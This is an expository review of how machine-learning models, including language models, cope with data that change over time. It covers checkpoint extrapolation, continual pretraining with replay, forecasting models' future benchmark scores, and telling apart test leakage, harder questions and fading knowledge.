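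The gain on news is less certain than it looks. The paper gives a single scale, 0.957, for the small model in all months, but doesn't state which months were used to choose it. If they included later months, downscaling had an advantage that a real user would not have.

### Why separate networks cannot be combined reliably

Two networks can make identical predictions with very different parameters. Take a network with two hidden units that calculates

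f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x) + a₂ max(0, w₂x).

With a₁ = w₁ = 1 and a₂ = w₂ = −1, the output is always x. Swapping the two units changes all four parameters but not the output. Suppose the data did not change between January and February, but January's training produced one version and February's the other. Their average has every parameter equal to 0, so it outputs 0 for every input instead of x. Extrapolating one full step from January through February gives a₁ = w₁ = −3 and a₂ = w₂ = 3, which makes the output 9x.

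Real networks have thousands of interchangeable units, and random starting values can also make training end in different places. Sequential fine-tuning reduces this problem because each month's training starts from the previous month's parameters, so the units tend to keep their roles. If every parameter in the example grows by 10% in size, from 1 to 1.1, the output changes from x to 1.21x. Extrapolation then gives 1.44x, which is a reasonable continuation.

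In the news experiments, all methods did better with sequential fine-tuning than when each month's training restarted from the original T5. Madaan and colleagues also simulated data whose true coefficients followed a smooth curve. Extrapolation worked well for linear regression, which has one best set of coefficients, but not for a neural network, even though a network trained on each period's data predicted that period just as well.

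Keeping the parameters aligned was still not enough. Madaan and colleagues tuned the step on future data to find out what would have been best for news summaries. The best step changed from month to month and was often below 1 or even negative.

A simple calculation, which isn't from their paper, shows how noise could cause this. Suppose that the ideal value of a parameter rises by d each period and that each checkpoint misses it by an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the extrapolated parameter in the next period is

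(1 − α)²d² + [(1 + α)² + α²]σ²,

which is smallest at

α = (d² − σ²)/(d² + 2σ²).

The best step is 1 without noise, 0.5 when d is twice σ, and 0 when d equals σ. With no drift, it is −0.5, which averages the last two checkpoints. Successively fine-tuned models share some of their errors, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why a trend must be large compared with the noise before extrapolation helps. *FreKoo++* (2026), which also extrapolates parameters, describes the same danger of fitting short-lived fluctuations and proposes a method meant to separate them from lasting drift.

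### Success that depends on future data

Earlier work had reported better results. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5 on text from a single year or month and subtracted the original parameters. They call the difference a time vector:

τₜ = θₜ − θ_pre.

To update a model from year j to a later year k, they combined its time vector with those of two language models trained on unlabelled text from the two years:

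τₖ ≈ α₁τⱼ + α₂τₖ(text) − α₃τⱼ(text).

One study updated a news summariser from 2012 to 2016 by adding the change in general news text between those years. The method needs no labelled summaries from 2016 for training, but it does need text from that year, so it can update a model once a new period has begun but doesn't forecast that period.

The larger problem, as Madaan and colleagues point out, is the choice of α₁, α₂ and α₃. Nylund and colleagues tried all 324 combinations on a grid and reported the best result for each target year, but a user in 2012 could not have known which combination would be best. The best of many results is also likely to be inflated by chance. If 324 equally good settings each had an independent measurement error of one point, the highest score would be about 2.9 points too high on average. The actual settings were similar and shared test examples, so the effect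 was probably smaller. In some tests, rescaling the old time vector alone also improved results, which suggests that some of the gain did not come from information about the new year.

Some of their results don't depend on tuning. For a task on political affiliation, they averaged the first-year and last-year models with equal weights. On the years between, the averaged model had an F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) of 0.777, compared with 0.697 for the last-year model and 0.834 for models trained on those years. Such averaging is useful for filling gaps in old data. But in a test with a smaller T5, averaging the models from all years gave only 0.608, compared with 0.785 for one model trained on all years together.

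Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, apply time vectors to document search and report that extrapolation also works for future periods. Their other results show that adapting a search model to the wrong date can make it perform worse than the original. A model adapted to 2018 scored 38.7 out of 100 on questions about 2018, compared with 31.3 for the original, but on questions about 2021 it scored 11.6, compared with 35.2 for the original.

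### Tuning with past data only

Madaan and colleagues avoid the leak by rehearsing each forecast one period earlier. At the end of month 24, the procedure is:

1. For each candidate step α, calculate θ₂₃ + α(θ₂₃ − θ₂₂), as if month 24 had not happened yet.
2. Test these models on validation data from month 24 and keep the best α.
3. Use that α with checkpoints 23 and 24 to make the model for month 25 and later.

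The user repeats this every month. The same rehearsal works for averaging and downscaling.

Rehearsal doesn't guarantee a good choice. The search range for the extrapolation step ran from −1 to 1, so it included leaving the model almost unchanged. Yet extrapolation lost 10.8 points on portraits, so steps that did well in rehearsal must have been poor for later years. One reason may be that rehearsal tests only one period ahead, whereas the final scores covered up to ten years. Rehearsing a longer horizon leaves fewer and older rehearsals. For a 12-month horizon at the end of month 24, for example, the user would have to extrapolate from checkpoints 11 and 12.

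*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) shows how much reported progress can depend on tuning. (Cho also co-wrote the 2025 comparison.) The paper studies methods that learn new image classes in stages. Researchers usually tune these methods on the same sequence of classes they use for the final scores, and many even tune on the test data. Cha and Cho instead chose settings on one dataset and tested them on another with the same number of stages and classes. They tried 30 random settings for each method, each with five orders of the classes. The study took more than 8,000 runs.

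On the data used for tuning, newer methods generally beat older ones, as in the published results. On the second dataset, several of the newest did worse than methods from years earlier, and one sometimes failed to train. Differences between the datasets, rather than overfitting, may explain part of this. The experiments also involve new classes rather than drift, but the same check is easy to apply to drifting data by choosing settings on early years and keeping them fixed for all later ones.

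It would be a good test for the strongest recent result in favour of extrapolation. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* writes each change to a pretrained network as B × F(t) × A. The matrices A and B are the same for all periods, and only the small matrix F(t) changes with time. This keeps the checkpoints in common coordinates, so the method can extrapolate F(t) alone. On real data it ranked first in nine of ten settings, against rivals that included incremental fine-tuning and training on the last period only. This contradicts the 2025 conclusion, at least for this kind of model. However, the ten settings combine different networks with only four datasets, three of them from Wild-Time, and results for two networks on the same dataset are not independent evidence about the future.

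### Choosing a steadier architecture

A user can also try to improve the most recent model by training a different kind of network. In a July 2026 study, Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the architectures that fit the training period best often decay fastest, while frozen pretrained encoders decay more slowly. A frozen pretrained encoder is a network that others have trained on a large collection of images or text. The user keeps it fixed and trains only a small final part.

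Their averages for the yearbook portraits support this if one measures decay in percentage points. The last column gives the decay as a share of the accuracy above 50%, the level of random guessing:

| Network | In-period | Later | Decay, points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Largest residual network | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
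| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

DINOv3-S lost the fewest points of the nine frozen encoders, but its accuracy was low to begin with. By the last measure, eight of the nine decayed faster than every convolutional and residual network in the study. All nine were less accurate on later portraits than any of those networks. The frozen encoders' advantage in points lost also depends on the training cutoff. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, frozen encoders lost an average of 21.4 points and convolutional networks lost 16.7.

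Results on text are also mixed. On Amazon reviews, the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest rise in squared error, 0.043, compared with 0.128 for one recurrent network. But its error on later data was still higher than the recurrent network's, at 0.849 against 0.824. On research preprints, AUC fell by about three points for most models and by 6.5 for DeBERTa-v3. These results support comparing architectures on later data, but not preferring frozen encoders in general.

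Pretraining can also leak information from the future. All the text models that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves use word representations from RoBERTa, released in 2019, even when the training cutoff is 2000 or 2014. They note that in the preprint experiments, the encoder had already learned the vocabulary of later years. T5, used in the news experiments, has the same problem because its developers trained it on web pages collected in 2019. The comparison between ways of combining checkpoints is still fair because they all start from the same T5, but the measured decay may be smaller than a user in 2012 would have seen.

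### The apparent conflict with learned example weights

MuScaTeL's lead over ERM on five years of later photos doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 result, because Madaan and colleagues didn't test MuScaTeL or any other method that learns a weight for each training example. Their new methods combine finished checkpoints without returning to the old data, whereas MuScaTeL needs that data for training. Their experiments show that simple arithmetic on checkpoints is unreliable, but don't directly test whether choosing better training examples helps.

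Which baseline is harder to beat depends on the data, so a method that beats ERM may still do worse than the most recent model. On paper titles, the most recent model beat ERM by 4.5 points. On the photos, though, models that learned batch by batch did worse than models trained on all the data at once.

Madaan and colleagues ask for explicit assumptions about the drift because no method can do well in every possible future. MuScaTeL assumes that old examples lose their value gradually, at a rate that depends on their content. Jain and Shenoy also tried more general functions of content and age, but the added complexity didn't help. Methods that take time as a model input assume instead that a pattern in the drift will continue. These assumptions can hold for one dataset and fail for another, so a method may be well worth using even if it isn't the best on every dataset.

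A fair comparison would give every method the same labelled data up to the cutoff, the same amount of computing and the same number of settings to try. The baselines would be the most recent model, ERM, and ERM with simple exponential decay, the last to show whether learning a weight for each example adds anything. Each method's settings would be tuned on a near-future validation window. The method would then be retrained on all the data up to the cutoff and tested on later periods that had not been used for any choice.

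### Too few separate futures

Such a comparison also needs many different test periods, and these are scarce. Madaan and colleagues name the lack of public datasets with finely spaced dates as a main obstacle. Even where there are many cutoffs, their test periods overlap. A model from January and one from February, each scored over the following 12 months, share 11 of those months. Counting only test windows that don't overlap leaves very few in the 2025 comparison:

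| Data | Length | Horizon | Cutoffs | Separate test windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News text | About 60 months | 12 months | About 48 | 4 |
| Portraits | 84 years | 10 years | 74 | 8 |
| Satellite images | 16 years | 6 years | 10 | 2 |
| Headlines | 7 years | 3 years | 4 | 2 |
| Paper titles | 16 years | 6 years | 10 | 2 |

If two methods are equally good, the chance that one of them wins every window is 50% with two separate windows, 12.5% with four and 0.8% with eight. So only the portraits could show a consistent winner on their own. Retraining with other random seeds doesn't help, because it measures how much results vary by chance in training, not how much they would vary in a different future. Dividing the same years into weeks helps little, since one election or epidemic can affect many weeks at once.

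Pooling datasets is more promising. The five datasets in the table have 18 separate windows in total. If the windows were independent, two equally good methods would split them 14 to 4 or more unevenly only about 3% of the time. Beating the most recent model in at least 14 windows would therefore be strong evidence that a method is better on average, though users would still have to judge whether their own data drift in a similar way.

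## Language models updated month by month

Web text offers many more closely spaced dates than most of the datasets in that comparison. Common Crawl has published snapshots of the web for more than a decade, and language model developers train on them. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built the *TiC-LM* benchmark from 114 monthly crawls dating from 2013 to 2024. They revealed the crawls one at a time to models of up to 3 billion parameters, so each month's model could learn only from that month and earlier ones.

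Language models go out of date. In a 2024 workshop version of *TiC-LM*, models trained on text from before 2023 had up to 45% higher perplexity on nouns in 2024 Wikipedia articles than on nouns in older articles.

### What the later-month score measures

The results of such an experiment fill an accuracy matrix. For web text, the entries are losses instead of accuracies, so lower is better. Li and colleagues average the entries separately for the same month (the diagonal), earlier months (all entries to its left) and later months (all entries to its right). They call the later-month average forward transfer, although the 2017 formula uses only the entries one period ahead.

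The difference is large with 114 months. To save computing, Li and colleagues scored only 12 checkpoints, roughly a year apart. Twelve evenly spaced dates give 66 pairs of a checkpoint and a later date. Only 11 are a year apart, and the average gap is a little over four years. The later-month score therefore mostly measures how models perform years after their last update, and next month's text has little or no effect on it.

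*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that a language model's performance falls smoothly as the time gap between training and test text grows, and that the drop is larger when the test text comes after the training text than when it comes before. This is a further reason to doubt that validating a language model on the oldest data can substitute for testing it on later data.

### Replay and learning rates

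A model trained on each month's crawl in turn gradually loses what it learned from older crawls. Replay reduces this loss by mixing text from earlier months into the current month's training. One version gives every month so far an equal share, so the newest crawl supplies 1% of the text in month 100. Another fixes the newest crawl's share at 50%, so each of the 99 older crawls supplies about 0.5% in month 100. This fixed ratio has the same shape as the best weights for random drift, and training on the months in order further favors recent text.

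The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects how much a model forgets. In ordinary training it rises quickly to a peak and then declines along a cosine curve, ending so low that the model would learn little from another month of text. The simplest remedy is to restart the curve every month from the same peak. Each restart lets the model learn quickly, but also makes it forget some of what it learned before. An autoregressive schedule lowers the peak from one month to the next, so later months of text change the model less. This reduces forgetting, but the model may learn new facts too slowly.

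On general web text, combining the autoregressive schedule with fixed-ratio replay gave about the same loss as retraining from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less compute. A model replaced every two years is a year old on average, which makes it easier to match than one retrained more often. But if each run used the same compute, retraining from scratch every month would take 24 times as much compute as retraining every two years, or about 62 times as much as the monthly updates.

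The best amount of replay depended on the subject. *TiC-LM* also tests models on Wikipedia, questions and answers from StackExchange sites, and the documentation of programming libraries. Replay was crucial for general web text, where a page from 2015 is often still a good example of how people write about its subject. It hurt on fast-changing subjects such as PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. When a new release renames a function, the correct answer to the same question changes, which is called concept drift. Replaying old instructions teaches the model the wrong answer again and takes up training that could have gone to the new documentation.

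A single replay ratio for all web text is therefore a compromise between topics. In principle, a scorer like MuScaTeL's could give old PyTorch pages less weight than old geometry pages, but the replay ratios above depend only on a page's date.

The order of training text matters even when a model isn't updated later. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* compares 6-billion-parameter models trained on crawls in chronological order with models trained on shuffled crawls. Both did equally well on general language tasks and common knowledge. On more than 7,000 questions about facts tied to particular times, the models trained in order had more recent and more precisely dated knowledge. The shuffled models knew older periods best, possibly because older facts appear more often in the combined text. The ordered models' advantage in being up to date may or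 may not carry over to text written after training.

### Keeping later months out of training

Tuning on future data is only one way in which a benchmark can give a method information that a real user would lack. The preparation of the data can also leak it. Li and colleagues took three precautions:

1. **No filter trained on later months.** Developers often use a trained classifier to select web pages of high quality. A classifier trained on text from 2024 might prefer pages from 2015 about people or products that only later became important. The 2015 model would then know more about its future than any model could have known at the time.
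2. **Deduplication within each month.** Crawls contain many copies of the same text. Suppose a page stays online unchanged from 2015 to 2024. Removing all copies but the latest would delete it from the 2015 crawl because of something that happened afterwards. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within a month, which requires no knowledge of other months.
3. **Tuning on the first ten steps.** They chose learning rates and other settings on the first ten months and kept them for the remaining years.

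The second precaution also affects what the later-month score measures, because the same page can appear in the training text and again in a later month's test text. In crawls from 2024 and 2025, only about 30–40% of web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. If 65% of a month's test text consists of old pages on which the model's loss hasn't changed, and its loss on new pages has risen by 0.10, the overall loss rises by only 0.035. A user who mostly asks about new material would notice a decline almost three times as large as the measured one. The repeated pages make drift look milder, but they aren't a leak, since a real model would also have trained on them.

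The third precaution also has a drawback. As with rehearsals one period ahead, the settings that work best over a few months may not work best over several years. Ten months contain gaps of at most nine months, averaging under four, while the final scores cover gaps averaging more than four years. In the tuning results, the average loss on later months, measured relative to a reference model, was 0.039 over the first ten months and 0.161 over the whole period.

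### Updating finished models

Few organisations train a language model from scratch, but many could update an existing one. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such updates on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families. Five had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and Gemma's was August 2024. The researchers continued training each model on educational web pages from crawls made after its cutoff, up to June 2025. Their main training set had 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A broader set of 40 billion tokens, with a lower quality threshold, added little.

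They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. The score is macro-F1, which averages a classification score between 0 and 1 over the possible answers. The table shows how much each model gained, with questions grouped by date:

| Model | Before its cutoff | After its cutoff | After all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
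| OLMo 2, 7B | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Average | +0.027 | +0.043 | +0.028 |

Only the last column measures forward transfer. The questions in the middle column come from roughly the same months as the new training text, so they test whether a model has learned about that period. Öncel and colleagues generated the questions for the last column from pages published after the final crawl, and five of the six models improved on them. Some of these gains are small, given that repeating two of the training runs changed scores by as much as 0.015.

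The average gain on future questions, 0.028, is almost the same as the gain on questions from before the cutoff, 0.027. The new training text can't have added much about events before 2024 that the models hadn't already had a chance to learn, but it could have repeated earlier material. Öncel and colleagues believe it repeated a lot, because most of the pages were on sites that earlier crawls had visited. This repetition would act as unplanned replay. Alternatively, further training on good educational text may have made the models better at answering questions of this kind, whatever the date. The study didn't train the same models on 6 billion tokens of similar text from before the cutoff, which would separate the effect of recent text from the effect of more training.

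Some evidence points to an effect of recency. On dated questions, the updated models' advantage grew steadily towards the present and was larger after the cutoff than before. But Öncel and colleagues tried two to nine learning rates for each model and reported the best-performing one, which probably makes the first two columns somewhat too favourable.

Many answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions from after the cutoff, the larger OLMo model corrected 25.3% of all answers but got another 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Across 191 combinations of model, settings and question set, each extra correct answer came with about 0.6 newly wrong ones. Intermediate learning rates worked best, since low rates taught the models little and high rates caused at least as much forgetting as learning. For Gemma, the best rate for news questions was about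 a tenth of the best rate for general tasks. Öncel and colleagues recommend choosing the rate on held-out data from the target period, which is close to using a near-future validation window.

### Training on company filings year by year

Predicting share prices from company reports is a harder test of forward transfer, because the useful signal is weak and may not last. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses annual reports that American companies filed between 2015 and 2020. The language model Qwen3-8B predicts from a report's full text whether the company's share price will be higher or lower 30 days later. The researchers train it on about 500 reports from each year in turn, and after each year they test it on about 50 held-out reports from every year in the series.

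The study compared eight ways of updating the model. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) trains the new model on the new reports with a loss that also pulls its predictions towards those of the previous year's model. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on future years and stayed at about 50% on past years. SDPO, which learns from the previous model's better and worse answers, also maintained its accuracy on future years. So did Cartridges, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on on all reports so far. Its accuracy was 55–58% on both past and future years.

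Other methods did worse. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed near chance. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct predictions, lost accuracy on both past and future years, probably because the outcomes were so noisy that it often rewarded bad reasoning that happened to give the right prediction. Two methods that change the model's instructions instead of its parameters also did poorly on future years. One of them added general advice on financial analysis that didn't help with later reports.

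The results fit the trade-off between outdated data and random variation. When each year's reports are noisy and contain little signal, keeping the new model close to the previous one has an effect similar to using a longer window of data.

However, they are weak evidence for a ranking of methods. The last future score can only come from a model trained through 2019 and tested on 2020, so it is based on about 50 reports. An accuracy of 62% is 31 correct predictions out of 50, and coin tosses would do at least that well 6% of the time. With eight independent methods, the chance that at least one would reach 62% by luck is about 39%. A model that always predicted the same direction would also score 62% in a year when 62% of the share prices moved that way. SDFT did no better than chance on past years, which is suspicious because a lasting pattern should help with those too. Ordinary fine-tuning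 also used a learning rate ten times lower than SDFT's, because it broke down at the higher rate, so the anchor is not the only difference between the two methods.

Anchoring can be a disadvantage when a fact has changed and the model should drop the old answer. The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. SDFT learned few of the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Some of the "changes" were only differences in formatting, so the researchers repeated the test with a cleaner selection and a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. SDFT no longer lost accuracy on unchanged facts, but it still didn't learn the new ones. SDPO did learn some, scoring 0.22 in the last month compared with 0.17 for the original model, which was about as good as GRPO. Staying close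 to the previous model therefore doesn't always prevent a model from learning new facts.

### How far ahead an updated model has to work

Forward transfer depends on R(j−1, j), while the gain from keeping up to date is R(j, j) − R(j−1, j). Öncel and colleagues measured both by updating the 3-billion-parameter Llama model three times, with half a year of text each time:

| Questions from | Original model | After early 2024 | After late 2024 | After early 2025 |
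|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

The model trained up to early 2024 scored 0.535 on questions from late 2024, and the next version scored 0.576 on questions from early 2025. Forward transfer averages about 0.05 relative to the original model. Training on text from each period then added only 0.003 and 0.013, which is within the variation between repeated runs. In this experiment, using the most recent model for another six months would have given almost the same scores as updating it.

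The first update also helped more with questions from early 2025 (0.059) than with questions from early 2024 (0.024), although the model had seen no text from 2025. The model may have learned background about stories that continued into 2025, or it may have become better at answering questions in general. The experiment covers one model and one series of updates, so it can't show how often developers need to update.

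Suppose a developer needs two months to process a crawl, train on it and test the result, and releases a new version every month. Each version enters use two months after its last training text and is replaced a month later. If the developer updates every two years instead, with the same delay, each version has to work until 26 months after its last training text.

As with classifiers A and B, the best choice may depend on this horizon. An average taken mostly over gaps of several years could favour a method that replays more old text, even if another method did better over the first few months. A developer who releases a model every month would learn more from a test on text two to three months ahead, with a separate score for pages that no earlier crawl contained. TiC-LM's later-month average is more useful to someone who downloads an open model and keeps it for years.

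## Forecasting a model's future score from its past scores

One way to estimate how a language model will score on text that doesn't exist yet is to test it on questions from several past years and see how its score changes. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum treat such scores as a time series and try to predict the next one.

### Models trained on a single year

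Thomas and colleagues first measured how much the age of the training text matters. They used three collections of filtered web text, which start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. For every year of each collection, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on about 8.2 billion tokens from that year alone. They tested each model on text from every year in its collection. TiC-LM's models, by contrast, carry over what they learned from earlier months.

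Text from some years is easier to predict than text from others, so they compare excess losses:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on year t itself removes differences in difficulty, much as Iovine and colleagues' ratio does for accuracies. Here are some invented losses:

| | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
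|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 | 2.90 | 2.88 |
| Trained on 2020 | 2.96 | 2.78 |

Raw loss hides how much worse the 2015 model does on newer text, because its loss is slightly lower on 2020 text (2.88) than on text from its own year (2.90). Its excess loss over the 2020 model on 2020 text is 2.88 − 2.78 = 0.10. The 2020 model's excess loss over the 2015 model on 2015 text is 2.96 − 2.90 = 0.06. Using excess loss matters for real web text, which became easier to compress over the period.

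In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap in years, and faster when the test text was newer than the training text. This is probably because later text contains much of the earlier text, since old pages stay online and people keep writing about past events. Training text from 2015, however, contains nothing about later events such as COVID-19.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes the same asymmetry in models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web text up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. Even after fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test data, each year of mismatch in pretraining lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 points for a year of mismatch in fine-tuning.

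Some of the measured drift comes from changes in the crawler rather than in the web. In 2017, Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one of the three collections and tripled in the other two.

### Predicting the next score

The main study covers 19 open models: 13 from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, plus versions of the six Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Thomas and colleagues tested them on 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents, matching legal citations and answering questions about the news. The datasets span between seven and 21 years. The models stay fixed, and only the dates of the questions change. A predictor receives a model's scores on earlier questions and estimates its score for the next year or month. The main predictors are:

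- **Historical mean:** the average of all earlier scores, which resembles a benchmark that reports one figure for all dates.
- **Latest score:** the score from the most recent period, unchanged.
- **Exponential smoothing:** a running estimate that moves a fraction α of the way towards each new score, so the weight of older scores decays exponentially.
- **Linear trend:** a straight line through the past scores, extended by one period.
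- **Chronos-2:** a pretrained time-series model that continues the sequence of scores.

The last column of the table below comes from a separate test on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated problems from programming contests that Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LiveCodeBench*. This test used the published scores of 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The figures are average absolute errors in percentage points:

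| Predictor | 12 datasets, yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Using the latest score instead of the historical mean cut the error by about a third for yearly scores, a fifth for monthly scores and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. On the 12 datasets, these gains amount to about one point or less. (Monthly results leave out two of the 12, which lack usable monthly dates.)

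Scores also became less informative with age. On LiveCodeBench, assuming that a model's score would stay the same gave an average error of 8.2 points after one month and 18.7 points after 12 months, counting related models as one.

Most of these forecasts don't test forward transfer in the strict sense. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and four of the 12 datasets end by 2022. When a predictor uses a model's score on 2015 questions to estimate its score on 2016 questions, the model may have trained on text from both years. This test measures how scores vary with the date of the question, which may differ from how they change after training ends.

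### Choosing the next period's best model

Suppose that a company must choose between models C and D for use in 2026, and has tested both on questions from the five years before:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 82 | 80 | 77 | 74 | 71 |
| Model D | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 |

The predictors disagree about which model to use:

| Predictor | Model C | Model D | Choice |
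|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 76.8 | 72.0 | C |
| Latest score | 71.0 | 74.0 | D |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.1 | C |
| Linear trend | 68.4 | 75.0 | D |

If C scores 69 in 2026 and D scores 74, choosing C means scoring five points lower than the best model. Thomas and colleagues call this difference regret. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 also leads to choosing C, because it still weights C's early scores too heavily. With α = 0.8, it would lead to choosing D.

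In the study, each predictor chose a model from every possible shortlist of the 19 models. For yearly scores, both the latest score and Chronos-2 picked the next year's best model more often than the historical mean did, and their advantage grew as the shortlist got longer. They also roughly halved the share of choices with a regret of more than two points. The historical mean did worst on Wild-Time's paper titles, where it chose the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in all 11 test years, although the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model was the best in ten of them.

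With monthly scores, selecting models by Chronos-2's forecasts still worked better than selecting them by the historical mean, but selecting them by the latest score worked worse, even though the latest score was a more accurate forecast than the mean. To explain this, Thomas and colleagues split each forecast error into the average error for all models that month and a remainder specific to the model. The average can't change the ranking because it is the same for every model. Without it, the latest score's advantage over the historical mean fell from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2's fell only from 38.2% to 23.3%. A user choosing between models should therefore test how well a predictor forecasts the differences between them.

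Recent scores can also guide the choice of training data. Thomas and colleagues trained models on either all web text up to a cutoff or only the last five years of it. The model that scored better on the most recent yearly test also did better the next year in 97% of cases. On general web text, results from a five-year-old test predicted the better model only 51% of the time, about chance. On medical and physics-style research text, the age of the test mattered little, so how quickly a score loses its predictive value depends on the subject.

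They also continued training existing models on research preprints from a single year. The newest year was the best choice in only 12 of 18 cases. Choosing the year whose model scored best on current preprints cut the average regret in the following year by 87%. This supports testing on recent data even when the newest training data aren't the best.

### Harder questions, unfamiliar text and leaked answers

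A model can score lower on later questions because they are harder or because they concern things its training text didn't cover. The earlier scores may also have been too high because those questions or their answers leaked into the training data.

The experiment with single-year models includes a model trained on each test year, so it can separate how difficult a year's text is from how unfamiliar it is to the other models. The study of 19 models lacks this comparison and can't separate the two. In a smaller test, for example, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored higher on news questions from later years but lower on later citation-prediction tasks. The news questions may have become easier, or the training data may have covered recent news better.

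If questions get a little harder every year, a forecaster can predict the decline in scores without knowing its cause. Leakage is a bigger problem because its effect can end suddenly at the training cutoff. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems from before its cutoff, some of which it saw in training, and 45% of problems from after it. A forecast based on the earlier scores will be 15 points too high, however steady those scores were.

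Jain and colleagues found signs of such a drop on LiveCodeBench. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems published in May 2023 but almost none of those published that September. Models' scores on problems from another contest site, AtCoder, were fairly stable. A general weakness on newer problems would probably have lowered scores on both sites, so the likelier explanation is that older LeetCode problems had leaked into the training data. Similarly, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) reports that GPT models did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problems were published before the training cutoff. The models did worse on harder problems both before and after the cutoff.

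To check whether leakage explained their own results, Thomas and colleagues repeated the LiveCodeBench forecasts using only target months after each model's cutoff. The latest score then reduced the error by 49.4%. When the earlier months used for the forecast also all came after the cutoff, the reduction was 39.0%. Leakage before the cutoff therefore can't explain most of the benefit of recent scores. Harder contests and unfamiliar material are still possible causes, and this check can't separate them.

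A drop after the cutoff isn't proof of leakage either. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on questions about real events, such as whether a country would enter a recession. They kept only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so the answers could not have leaked. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions. When all five were tested over the same, shorter period, the differences nearly disappeared. Models probably know more about events close to their cutoff, and the resulting advantage on earlier questions can look like leakage.

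Zhang and Stadie prove that it is impossible to tell from a model's scores alone how much leakage improved them. They measure the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model's average loss before its cutoff is 0.15. Without leakage, the loss might have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions of the same kind would not narrow this range.

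Even partial leakage can greatly reduce the loss. If a forecast made without leakage is 0.4 and the event happens, the loss is 0.36. If leaked hints move the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 0.7, the loss is 0.09, which is 75% lower.

Separating the causes requires outside information, such as scores from comparison models with a later cutoff. Harder questions affect both groups of models, and knowledge fades gradually, but leakage should stop at a model's own cutoff. On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie compared older models with models that had 2025 cutoffs. GPT-4o's advantage on earlier problems jumped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested. When Zhang and Stadie compared problems of similar difficulty, GPT-4o's result held, but Claude's became marginal.

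The absence of a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff doesn't show that a test is free of material the model trained on. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) asked three models to fill in blanks in abstracts of mathematics papers, and accuracy was 3.5 to 5.3 points lower for papers from after the cutoff. But eight models showed no such decline on multi-step questions that a language model had written from papers. Rewriting LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions also removed the clear drop seen on the original problems. Training on the source of a question may not help a model answer it in a new form, so the apparent rate of decay can depend on how the questions are written.

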